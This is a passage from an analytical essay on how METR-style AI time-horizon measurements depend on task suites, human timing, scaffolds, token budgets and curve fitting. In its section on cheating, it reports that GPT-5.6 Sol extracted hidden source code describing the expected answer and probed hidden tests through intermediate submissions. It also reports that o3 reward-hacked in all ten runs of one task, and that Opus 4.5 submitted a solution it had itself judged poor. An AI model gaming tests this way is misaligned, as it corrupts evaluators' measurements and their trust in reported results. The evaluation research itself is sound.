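The essay also argues that companies could raise their models' scores without making them better at long tasks in general. The HCAST paper describes the tasks publicly, and many of those near the 2025 horizons involve cybersecurity or machine learning, skills that AI companies work hard to improve anyway. A company could raise its measured horizon unintentionally by training on similar work. The growth on these tasks would be real, but it would be weaker evidence of progress on other long tasks.

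A third objection is that the exponential trend might be almost built into the method's logistic curve. The essay assumed a fixed slope of 0.7 and recovered the trend from the models' overall scores alone, without knowing which tasks they had solved. A METR employee, replying in a personal capacity, tried a different curve and still found exponential growth. The employee explained that the suite's tasks are spread fairly evenly across doublings of length, while the models' overall scores rise at a roughly steady rate. Each equal gain in score therefore adds about one more doubling to the horizon.

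This answers the objection about the curve, but it also shows how much the measured horizon depends on the tasks. Another commenter on *How to game the METR plot* noted that GPT-5 scored about 70% overall and Claude Opus 4.5 about 75%, yet Opus 4.5 had twice the horizon. Ignoring the weights, five percentage points of a 170-task suite is eight or nine tasks. If the suite had contained more tasks of the kind that Opus 4.5 solved and GPT-5 failed, the gap between the models would have been larger.

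The range of task lengths also affects how regular the results look. When a commenter removed the tasks that take humans under a minute, human time explained about 51% of the variation in success, down from about 83%, although success still declined by nearly the same amount with each doubling of length. One of the suite's creators replied that a narrower range of lengths naturally lowers this percentage. That is correct, but it means that 83% overstates how well human time predicts success among the longer tasks that distinguish today's models.

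METR's intervals already reflect the small number of tasks, because the resampling behind them varies which tasks are included. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on TH1 was four hours and 49 minutes, with an interval from one hour and 49 minutes to over 20 hours. In a March 2026 analysis, METR called the task distribution the most important source of uncertainty in its horizons, often a factor of two in either direction. The objection about 14 tasks therefore applies more to people who quote single horizons than to METR. In the same discussion, a co-author of the original paper said the limited number and distribution of tasks is one of the main reasons people read too much into time horizons.

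However, resampling cannot reveal a problem that affects the whole suite. If nearly all the tasks come from fields that AI companies prioritise, every resampled suite will have the same bias.

### Public and private tasks

About 15% of the tasks in TH1.1 are public: one of the 66 very short ones, 28 of the 157 from HCAST and all five from RE-Bench. A model might have seen these tasks or their solutions in training, so METR recalculated the horizons using only the private tasks. For most models, the 50% horizon changed by no more than 5–10%, sometimes upwards. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

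Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench. On four of its machine learning tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%.

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR considers the scores legitimate because RE-Bench tasks involve optimisation, such as making a program run better or faster, and Opus 4.6 is strong at other optimisation tasks. METR's explanation is that a few tasks can greatly affect a model's horizon.

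The tasks in a suite can have an even larger effect on the apparent growth between two models. Cotra gives Claude Opus 4.5's horizon as about five hours and says Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later. A rise from five hours to 12 in that time implies a doubling time of two months. With Opus 4.6 at just over seven hours and Opus 4.5 roughly unchanged, it is nearly five months. Two models are too few to estimate a trend, but a sudden jump by the newest model often attracts the most attention.

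The lower horizon is not necessarily more accurate. Leaving out the public tasks removes all of RE-Bench, so it changes the mix of work as well as reducing the risk that a model has seen the answers. Separating these effects would require private optimisation tasks of similar length. Both estimates also fall within Opus 4.6's published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

### Saturation

That interval is so wide because Claude Opus 4.6 came close to saturating the suite. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks that take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably.

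To estimate a 50% horizon accurately, researchers need tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon, including many that the model usually fails. TH1.1 has few tasks that the strongest models usually fail, and no tasks longer than 30 hours. Its data can therefore rule out a horizon much below 12 hours more easily than one much above it, so the upper end of the interval is 5.5 times the estimate, while the lower end is less than half the estimate.

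When there are few failures on long tasks, the estimated horizon depends more on the assumed shape of the curve and on stray failures on short tasks. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method that had made the curves too shallow. The correction shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on those of earlier models, so the mistake had also affected the measured growth rate.

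METR warned in May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on TH1.1. At a doubling time of 131 days, going from 12 hours to 16 takes less than two months. METR had more than doubled the number of long tasks in January, but the suite could reliably measure the best models for only a few months after that.

Saturation can also bias a trend by excluding models from it. METR publishes a horizon only when it is confident in the estimate, and its page for TH1.1 listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a published horizon. Limited staff time may explain some of these gaps. But if the strongest models are missing because they exceed the suite's range, a trend fitted to the others will tend to underestimate growth.

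A suite needs longer tasks, not just more tasks, to keep up with growing horizons. At 131 days per doubling, horizons grow nearly sevenfold in a year. A suite whose longest tasks take 30 hours would need tasks of around 200 hours a year later to keep the same margin above the models' horizons. Each human attempt at a task that long would take about five working weeks.

Cotra, who works at METR, expected in March that her colleagues might struggle to create enough tasks from a similar distribution to measure horizons through the end of 2026. She also questions whether tasks lasting weeks are comparable to shorter ones. A month-long software project can often be split among people working in parallel, while debugging a single failing test is hard to divide. The longer the tasks in a suite, the more its designers have to decide what counts as one task. A colleague of Cotra's has suggested measuring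 task length by the calendar time a large human team would need instead of the time one person would take.

### What TH2 changed

TH2's longer tasks extend the range considerably. Faisal reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. In the update's title, Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure". METR also tested models on work that requires judgement, and Newsroom America reports that the models still fell short of people on it.

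The reported doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is 16% shorter than the 131 days METR found on TH1.1 for models since 2023. Switching from TH1 to TH1.1 had already shortened the doubling time by more than that, so a difference of this size is weak evidence that AI progress has accelerated. The choice of period also matters, since the doubling time on TH1.1 for models since 2024 was 89 days, which is shorter than the reported 110.

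The longer horizon also doesn't show which rate is right. Going from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon to a 40-hour working week takes 1.7 doublings, which is a little over six months at 3.6 months per doubling and about seven and a half months at 4.3. The uncertainty in Opus 4.6's horizon alone is much larger than that difference. Running the same models on TH1.1 and TH2 would be more informative, especially models from 2024 and 2025 that don't saturate either suite.

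### Checking whether a rate depends on the suite

A published growth rate is more trustworthy when the suite has many tasks near the horizon of every model in the trend. The total number of tasks can be misleading. TH1 had 170 tasks, but 66 of them took less than a minute and did little to distinguish 2025 models from one another.

Researchers with results for individual tasks can also leave out one task family (a group of similar tasks) at a time and recalculate the rate. TH1.1 has about 80 families of one to 20 tasks each. METR gives tasks in large families less weight, but a family of 20 still counts as much as four or five unrelated tasks. If the rate changes sharply when one family is left out, the trend may mostly reflect progress on that kind of task. Leaving out one model at a time, as AISI did for its cybersecurity trend, does not test for this, because every model attempted the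 same tasks.

When a suite changes, the most useful comparison is the ratio of each model's new horizon to its old one. If the ratio is about the same for old and new models, the new tasks have changed the level of the horizons but not their growth rate. For TH1.1, the ratio was 0.65 and 0.42 for the two versions of GPT-4, but between 1.07 and 1.55 for the models from 2025. A ratio that rises with release date, as this one does, makes measured growth faster on the new suite even when the models are the same.

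## Timing the human work

When METR moved to TH1.1, it added new tasks and changed the human times of 26 existing ones. Every horizon depends on these times, which are much less certain than the models' results. Timing errors change the growth rate only if they differ between short and long tasks, and the longest tasks have the poorest data.

### Timed attempts and estimates

According to Fithian, METR typically had about four people attempt each task in TH1.1 and averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 29% of the tasks, it had no usable timings because nobody had tried the task or too few people had completed it. A researcher estimated how long those tasks would take, sometimes after consulting an expert.

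Estimates are far more common among long tasks. METR relied on them for 26 of the 31 longest, which Cotra gives as one reason the horizons of the newest models are so uncertain.

In March 2026, METR calculated how far off its human task times were likely to be. It treated each time as the task's true length multiplied by a random factor, and used tasks with several successful attempts to estimate how much that factor varied. About 80% of single attempts fell within a factor of about three of the true length, so a two-hour task could easily be timed at 40 minutes or six hours. On METR's figures, averaging four successful attempts would narrow that 80% range to a factor of about 1.6.

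METR tested its estimates by comparing them with the times of people who later completed the same tasks. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the actual times. This check covers only tasks that someone finished, so the estimates for tasks no one finished could be less accurate.

### Which errors change the growth rate

A simple formula covers both harmless and harmful errors:

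recorded time = *c* × (true time)^*g*

The constant *c* affects all tasks equally, so it changes the horizons but not the doubling time. The exponent *g* is the number of recorded doublings for each true doubling of length. If *g* is 1.2, a horizon that has truly doubled five times appears to have doubled six times. The correction is therefore:

true doubling time = *g* × measured doubling time

If *g* is 1.2, a measured doubling time of 4.3 months is really about 5.2 months, so horizons grow fivefold a year instead of sevenfold. The table compares the two kinds of error. Its last column assumes that the time for the four-minute task is correct.

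| True human time | Recorded time with *c* = 2 | Recorded time with *g* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 8 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 1 hour | 2 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 15 hours | 30 hours | 44 hours |

Errors in human task times affect the trend between two models only if the errors near one model's horizon differ from those near the other's. On TH1.1, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which is 7.7 doublings in 35 months, or 4.6 months per doubling. For the true doubling time to be 20% longer, METR would have to overstate the length of 12-hour tasks about 2.4 times as much as that of tasks lasting a few minutes. An error that large is possible when most of the long tasks have only estimated times, but those estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction on average.

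### Random errors at the long end

Even random errors in time estimates can change the measured growth rate. If ten tasks each take ten hours, the estimates might put some at five hours and others at 25, and every 25-hour estimate would be too high. METR therefore thinks the recorded times for most of its longest tasks are probably too long. This inflates the horizon of a strong model that solves them but barely affects weaker models, which mostly fail them.

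METR estimated the size of this effect by adding more random error to the human times, recalculating the horizons, and extrapolating back to zero error. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 36%, from 12 hours to seven hours and 38 minutes. The horizons of models released before Claude Opus 4.5 changed little. The adjustment is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. As a simpler check, it capped every task at eight hours, which shortened the horizons of recent models by 10–15%.

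The effect of this timing error on the growth rate depends on the period measured. With the 36% reduction, the doubling time over the three years between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 rises from 4.6 months to 5.0, or about 9%. Over the less than nine months between Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, and Opus 4.6, it rises from 3.0 months to 3.9, or about 30%.

### The November 2026 reanalysis

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis also counted the failed attempts that METR leaves out, which raised the horizons by 28–47%. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% throughout the reanalysis.

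The variation that shifted horizons by a factor of 2.3 does not test the doubling time if it applied the same error to every task.

The result for failed attempts is more informative because people fail more often on long tasks, so counting those failures could have changed the trend. Raising the weakest model's horizon by 28% and the strongest model's by 47% would add only 0.2 doublings to the 7.7 between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6. METR's own adjustment for random error also changes the doubling time over that period by slightly less than 10%. Long-run growth rates are therefore fairly robust to the timing errors that researchers have been able to test, but rates over a year or less may not be.

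### Stronger people on harder tasks

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, and asked METR for the data to do so. If METR had assigned tasks this way, the recorded times for hard tasks would be too short compared with those for easy ones. In the formula, *g* would be less than 1, and the true growth rate would be higher than the measured one.

If the people who did the 12-hour tasks worked twice as fast as those who did the shortest tasks, the slower group would have needed 24 hours for the same work. Opus 4.6's horizon would then be 24 hours on a consistent scale. That would add one doubling to the growth since GPT-4 and shorten the doubling time from 4.6 months to 4.0.

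Leaving out failed attempts can have a similar effect even if METR assigns people to tasks at random. On a hard task, perhaps only the most skilled people finish, so the average includes only their times. According to *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, METR has given little weight to its data on human success rates because participants had poor incentives to complete long tasks. If the slowest people were the most likely to give up, the remaining times would again be too short.

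These biases work in the opposite direction to the overestimates among the longest tasks, but the two may not cancel out. The biases affect tasks that people were timed on, most of which take less than eight hours, while the overestimates probably matter most above eight hours. Measured growth could therefore be too slow while the best models' horizons are a few hours long and too fast once those horizons approach the length of the suite's longest tasks.

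Human failures matter even more for the horizon that *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes, which is the length of the longest tasks on which a model succeeds more often than people do. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's horizon, which uses a fixed 50% success threshold, doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. But if people gave up on long tasks because they had little reason to continue, their measured success rates on those tasks are too low. Strong models then appear to outperform people on longer tasks than they really would, which could explain part of the fast growth.

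### Newcomers and people who know the project

How long a task takes a person also depends on how well they know the work. The maintainers of METR's code repaired it 5 to 18 times faster than outside contractors did. If task lengths were based on the maintainers' times, and the gap were the same for every task, models would reach any given horizon 10 to 18 months later, assuming horizons double every 4.3 months.

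The gap probably varies by task. Someone who has never seen a project can look up a fact or pick out a file containing a password about as quickly as someone who has worked on it for years. But a long task may require understanding how a large system fits together and why earlier developers built it that way. If people who knew the project could do the 12-hour tasks in four hours but were no faster on the shortest ones, the doubling time between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, calculated from their times, would be about 5.7 months instead of 4.6.

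The opposite could happen if learning about a project takes a fixed amount of time. If a newcomer needs four hours to read the code before starting any repair, a repair that takes a maintainer 30 minutes would take the newcomer four and a half hours, nine times as long. A repair that takes a maintainer 20 hours would take the newcomer 24 hours, only 1.2 times as long. Using the maintainers' times would then make growth look faster. To find out which pattern holds, researchers would need to time both groups on the same tasks, including short and long ones.

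METR's tasks require little knowledge of a particular project, so the gap between the times of newcomers and of people familiar with the work may be modest within its suite. The gap is probably larger in ordinary jobs, where a growth rate based on newcomers' times is a weaker guide.

Human baselines also depend on the tools people use. *WeirdML Time Horizons* notes that METR allowed people to use language models on the RE-Bench tasks, whereas its own times are for a researcher working without AI. METR had fixed the human time for those tasks at eight hours, so AI help would have raised the score that models needed to reach rather than shortened the recorded time. Either effect makes models look weaker. If researchers time new tasks with people who use current AI tools, the times will also be shorter than those for similar tasks from a few years ago. Combining the two sets could make growth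 look slower than it was.

### Inferring human times from AI results

Since timing people is slow and expensive, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tried to infer human times from how well AI models do on each task. They began with a table of models' successes and failures on several benchmarks, in which about half the combinations of model and task had a result. From this they estimated an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task:

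log-odds of success = *a* × (ability − difficulty)

The factor *a* measures how sharply a task separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model has a 50% chance of success when its ability equals the task's difficulty. These difficulties have no natural unit, so Liu and colleagues used METR's 170 original tasks to convert them into human times. They fitted a straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time, and the line accounted for 81% of the variation.

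Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time, so a task two units harder than a typical one-hour task would take a person about five hours. The method can estimate how long a person would need for any task that enough models have attempted. Liu and colleagues applied it to software repairs, machine learning competitions, hacking challenges and work from 44 occupations. They estimated that the horizon of the best models doubled about every six months.

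BRIDGE's result does not independently check METR's human times, although Liu and colleagues describe it as independent support for METR's trend. If those times exaggerate the length of long tasks, so does BRIDGE's conversion from difficulty to human time. With *g* at 1.2, the true doubling time would be 7.2 months rather than BRIDGE's six.

The straight line is also doubtful for some task lengths. It fits METR's tasks well overall, but Fithian found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long are about equally difficult for AI. In that range, it is hard to tell from a model's results whether a task takes a person five minutes or 25. Liu and colleagues justify the line partly by assuming that AI capability grows exponentially and combining this with METR's finding that horizons do too, but that finding is the trend BRIDGE is meant to confirm.

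Comparing domains is harder still, because BRIDGE assumes that difficulty and human time are related in the same way for all kinds of work. In computer use, AI often fails tasks that take people only a few minutes. If models fail a two-minute website task as often as a two-hour programming task, BRIDGE will estimate that both take people two hours. The large gap between computer use and software would disappear, because the method would attribute the failures to the task's length instead of the models' weakness in computer use.

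BRIDGE also cannot reliably time tasks that no model has solved, because its difficulty estimates for them are unreliable. Liu and colleagues excluded such tasks from the hacking benchmark for this reason. The method is therefore least useful for the very long tasks that METR needs to add, though it could help find errors in the time estimates for existing tasks. For example, a task estimated at 20 hours that models solve as easily as most two-hour tasks would be a good candidate for a timed attempt.

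## Running the AI: scaffolds, computing budgets and cheating

A horizon depends on how long the tasks take humans and on how researchers run each model: the scaffold around it, its computing budget, and the rule for runs in which it games the scoring.

Like errors in human times, the setup changes the doubling time only if it affects some models more than others. A setup that improves over time, or suits newer models better, adds growth of its own:

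measured doublings a year = doublings from better models + doublings from the setup

If better models alone doubled the horizon every 4.3 months, METR's rate on TH1.1 since 2023, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year. If the setup also multiplied the newest model's horizon by twice as much as that of a model released a year earlier, it would add one doubling over that year and shorten the doubling time to 3.2 months. If the setup instead halved the newest model's horizon and left the older model's unchanged, the doubling time would rise to 6.7 months. The effect is smaller over longer periods. One extra doubling spread over three years would shorten the doubling time only from 4.3 to 3.8 months.

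Whether growth from the setup counts as an error depends on the purpose of the measurement. A forecast of what AI systems will do in practice should include better scaffolds, since users benefit from them too, but a comparison of the models themselves needs a setup that is equally good for all of them.

### METR's two evaluation systems

When METR changed its tasks for TH1.1, it also moved from Vivaria, its own evaluation software, to Inspect, an open-source system from AISI. To measure the effect of the move, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both systems, and three of them on the new suite as well. The table gives their 50% horizons in minutes.

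| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New suite, Vivaria | New suite, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | – | – |

METR also compared success rates task by task. On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria. METR considers this reasonable evidence that both were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon changed about as much as GPT-4o's but in the opposite direction. Its success rates did not differ significantly, so chance may explain the change. On the new suite, o3 did no worse under Inspect than under Vivaria.

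Differences of this size have a modest effect on the growth rate. From GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon on the old tasks doubled 5.0 times under Vivaria and 5.5 times under Inspect. The doubling time is therefore about 10% shorter under Inspect, mainly because GPT-4o did worse there.

The comparison suggests that moving similar scaffolds to different software makes little difference. It can't show how much a better scaffold would help, because METR used its own simple, general-purpose scaffolds in both systems.

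### Stronger scaffolds

METR mostly uses two scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. Before each step in Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and a third group rates the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the highest-rated action.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no statistically significant difference in time horizon on TH1.1 between two commercial coding tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and the scaffolds ReAct and Triframe, even though AI companies have put a lot of work into their coding tools. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of random resamplings of the data. GPT-5 had a longer horizon in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5%.

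The tools may have helped little because they are designed for users who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more, though no user was there to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code identified its solution as poor at the last step of its plan but submitted it anyway.

METR also had preliminary results suggesting that Opus 4.5 does better in the ReAct scaffold and GPT-5 in Triframe. Using one scaffold for every model would therefore favour some of them. METR now tries each new model on a small set of practice tasks and chooses a scaffold before the main test. This makes the comparison fairer, but the trend then includes any improvement in the available scaffolds.

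Scaffolds have mattered far more on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games run by the nonprofit ARC Prize. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes tests of its GPT-5.6 models. One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other enabled compaction, which replaces older parts of a long run with a summary. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold, at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own scaffold, according to Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026).

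These scores can't be converted into horizons, but they suggest why METR's result may not hold elsewhere. Letting a model remember what it has already tried can remove a serious obstacle, while adding more elaborate planning to a scaffold that already works may do little.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that the configuration of the computer running the tasks could alone shift coding scores by more than the few percentage points that often separate the top models. On TH1, the scores of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were only a few percentage points apart, even though Claude Opus 4.5 had twice the horizon.

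### Token budgets

The strongest evidence that the setup changes a growth rate comes from cybersecurity. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated time horizons at 80% success with budgets of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens per task. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. The doubling times in the table come from The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*.

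| Budget per task | Horizon of the best models | Doubling time | Doublings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million tokens | About 2 hours | 67–91 days | 4.0–5.4 |
| 50 million tokens | About 14 hours | 40–50 days | 7.3–9.1 |

The models and tasks are the same in both rows, but newer models gained more from the larger budget. AISI's earlier study with the security company Irregular, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, found the same pattern. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

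Longer tasks need more tokens, which helps explain the difference. For each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks, AISI took the successful run by any model that used the fewest tokens. Tasks that take a person ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens. In one simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens.

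A fixed computing budget cuts off the longest tasks first. This hardly affects an older model that can solve only short tasks, but it can greatly reduce the measured horizon of a newer one. Suppose the best model's horizon grows from one hour to eight hours in a year, doubling every four months. If the budget limits the newer model's measured horizon to four hours, the doubling time appears to be six months.

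AISI's method may exaggerate the effect somewhat. To estimate a horizon at a smaller budget, it counts only the successes reached within that many tokens. A model told it had only 2.5 million tokens might have used them more efficiently.

The token budget also complicates the comparison between cybersecurity and software. AISI had found similar doubling times for the two, but it allowed 2.5 million tokens per cyber task, while METR allowed Claude Opus 4.5 8 million and GPT-5 16 million. When METR raised the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code to 32 million, the horizon barely changed. The budget therefore probably made the measured cyber growth rate too low, but it may not have lowered the software rate. With enough tokens for every model, the cyber horizon might have grown clearly faster than the software horizon.

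METR's check covered one model from November 2025, so its result may not hold for the much longer tasks that newer models can attempt. AISI estimates that week-long tasks would need billions of tokens. On MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark where models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks.

### Which kinds of work benefit

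In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from three generations on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. They used the same basic scaffold throughout and raised the computing budget above what researchers usually allow. The table shows the average gains, in points out of 100.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Gain |
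|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Tokens still matter in software, despite the small gains there. The usual budgets were already large, and the increases were less than twofold. AISI found that going from one million tokens to ten million raised software scores by about 25%, so most of the benefit came within the usual range. On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models stopped improving within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens.

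FrontierMath is the clearest example of how a fixed budget could hide growth. The two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving at smaller budgets than most later models. The size of the effect is very uncertain because there were only 12 problems.

McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit more than one answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, further attempts added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, but only 9 when it was not. A horizon measured with that feedback is a poor guide to work where answers can't be checked immediately.

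### Budgets that grow from year to year

Evaluators may need larger budgets as tasks get longer, but a trend that combines small budgets for old models with large ones for new models will overstate growth. In AISI's figures, raising the budget 20-fold (4.3 doublings) lengthened the best models' horizon sevenfold (2.8 doublings), so each doubling of the budget added about 0.65 doublings to the horizon. At roughly that rate, an evaluator who quadrupled the budget every year and never retested older models could add up to 1.3 doublings a year to the measured growth, enough to make a doubling time of 4.7 months appear to be 3.1 months.

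The gains get smaller at very large budgets. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tracked four AI agents on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. The agents kept improving as the budgets grew, but at the largest budgets, the extra tokens would have helped more if spent on separate attempts than on extending a run.

If the price of a token falls, the horizon at a fixed cost grows faster than the horizon at a fixed number of tokens, because the same money buys a longer run. At AISI's conversion rate, halving the price every year would add about 0.65 doublings a year to the horizon's growth. The fixed-cost horizon is probably more useful for deciding whether AI can do a job affordably. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models by testing every generation over the same wide range of budgets.

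A single attempt with the larger budgets can be inexpensive. In AISI's tests with a budget of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and at most $60. But the total cost rises quickly because each model has to attempt many tasks several times.

### How cheating changes a horizon

Models sometimes pass a task without doing the work. METR says a model has cheated if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. Under METR's standard rule, a cheating run counts as a failure.

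This rule greatly affected the result when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in ReAct. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways. The last column compares each result with Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours.

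| Treatment of cheating runs | Horizon | 95% interval | Doublings since Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | About −0.1 |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | 2.6 |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – | At least 4.5 |

Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 less than five months earlier. Depending on the rule, the horizon had not grown, had doubled in under two months, or had doubled about once a month.

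METR does not consider any of the three horizons robust. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models. The suite's shortage of long tasks made the problem worse. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more.

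Each way of scoring a run in which the model cheats has its own bias. The model might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure can make the horizon too short. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Excluding cheating runs removed all of GPT-5.6 Sol's data for several informative long tasks.

The instructions can also change how often a model cheats. In a small replication, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, o3 cheated in all ten runs of a machine learning task. Clarifying the instructions didn't help, but telling the model more about its situation reduced cheating to three runs in ten. With so few runs, the exact rates are unreliable. METR counts cheating as failure, so a change in wording like this could turn automatic failures into honest attempts, some of which would succeed.

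Cheating affects the measured growth rate mainly if it becomes more or less common in newer models. If it becomes more common, METR's rule will tend to make growth look too slow, while cheating that reviewers miss will make it look too fast. Researchers can check how much the treatment of detected cheating affects the result by fitting the trend twice, counting every flagged run as a failure in the first fit and as a success in the second, and comparing the doubling times.

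## Fitting the success curve: why its steepness changes the growth rate

How much a model's horizon grows when the model improves depends on the slope of its success curve, which is the log-odds of success lost each time the time a human needs for a task doubles. A modest improvement that lengthens the horizon slightly on a steep curve can lengthen it many times over on a nearly flat one.

### From slope to doubling time

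On the success curve, the log-odds of success equal the slope times the number of doublings between a task's human time and the horizon. Each time the horizon doubles, the log-odds of success on a given task therefore rise by exactly the slope. The time this takes is the doubling time, which gives:

doubling time = slope ÷ log-odds gained per month

Suppose models gain 0.2 log-odds a month, enough to raise a 50% chance of success to 55%. If the slope is 0.6 log-odds per doubling of task length, the horizon doubles every three months. If the slope is 0.1, it doubles every half month. In both cases, the log-odds of success on each task rise equally fast, but in three months the first horizon doubles while the second grows 64-fold.

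Errors in human completion times affect this formula only through the slope, because the gain in log-odds of success on a fixed set of tasks does not depend on how long those tasks take people.

The formula also assumes that the success curves of successive models have the same slope. If newer models have steeper or shallower curves, the growth rate also depends on the success threshold.

### Similar doubling times, different rates of improvement

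METR measured a doubling time of 89 days, or 2.9 months, on TH1.1 for models since 2024. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found a doubling time of 2.7 months for text-based tasks from across the US economy. Going by these figures alone, AI is improving at almost the same speed on both kinds of work.

The slopes are very different, however. METR's original suite had an average slope of about 0.6. For TH1.1, the slope can be calculated from a fit in which METR used the same slope for all models. Adjusted for errors in human times, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon in that fit was 7 hours 51 minutes at 50% success and 1 hour 30 minutes at 80%. These horizons are 2.39 doublings apart and the log-odds differ by 1.39, so the slope is 0.58 per doubling. Mertens and colleagues' slope for the best models was 0.308 per tenfold increase in length, or 0.093 per doubling.

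The last three rows of the table apply the formula to these published figures. Neither group makes this comparison itself.

| | METR, TH1.1 since 2024 | Mertens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 2.9 months | 2.7 months |
| Slope | 0.58 | 0.093 |
| Log-odds gained per year | 2.4 | 0.41 |
| Success after a year on a task that models now solve half the time | 92% | 60% |
| Time for success on a task to rise from 10% to 90% | 1.8 years | 10.7 years |

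Measured in log-odds, models improved about six times as fast on METR's tasks as in Mertens and colleagues' data, although the horizon doubled slightly more slowly on METR's tasks. The ratio depends on the period, and is about four with METR's doubling time of 131 days since 2023, which implies a gain of 1.6 log-odds a year. Converting the 3.6-month doubling time reported for TH2 to log-odds would require the slope on TH2's longer tasks, which may not be close to 0.6.

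### The study of text-based work

Mertens and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, a research group, started with O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to pick out tasks on which AI could save at least 10% of a worker's time, which left 11,768 of 18,786. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long and with all the information needed to do the task. Forty-one models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered in no more than 700 words.

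People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, as a manager would see them, and were not told that AI had written them. Each person rated five models' answers to an example and estimated how long the task would take. A score of at least 7 meant that an answer was usable without edits, and counted as a success. The results published in July 2026 cover 6,648 tasks, 12,078 examples and 60,845 ratings. The median task took 2.75 hours. A tenth of tasks took half an hour or less, and another tenth took 25 hours or more.

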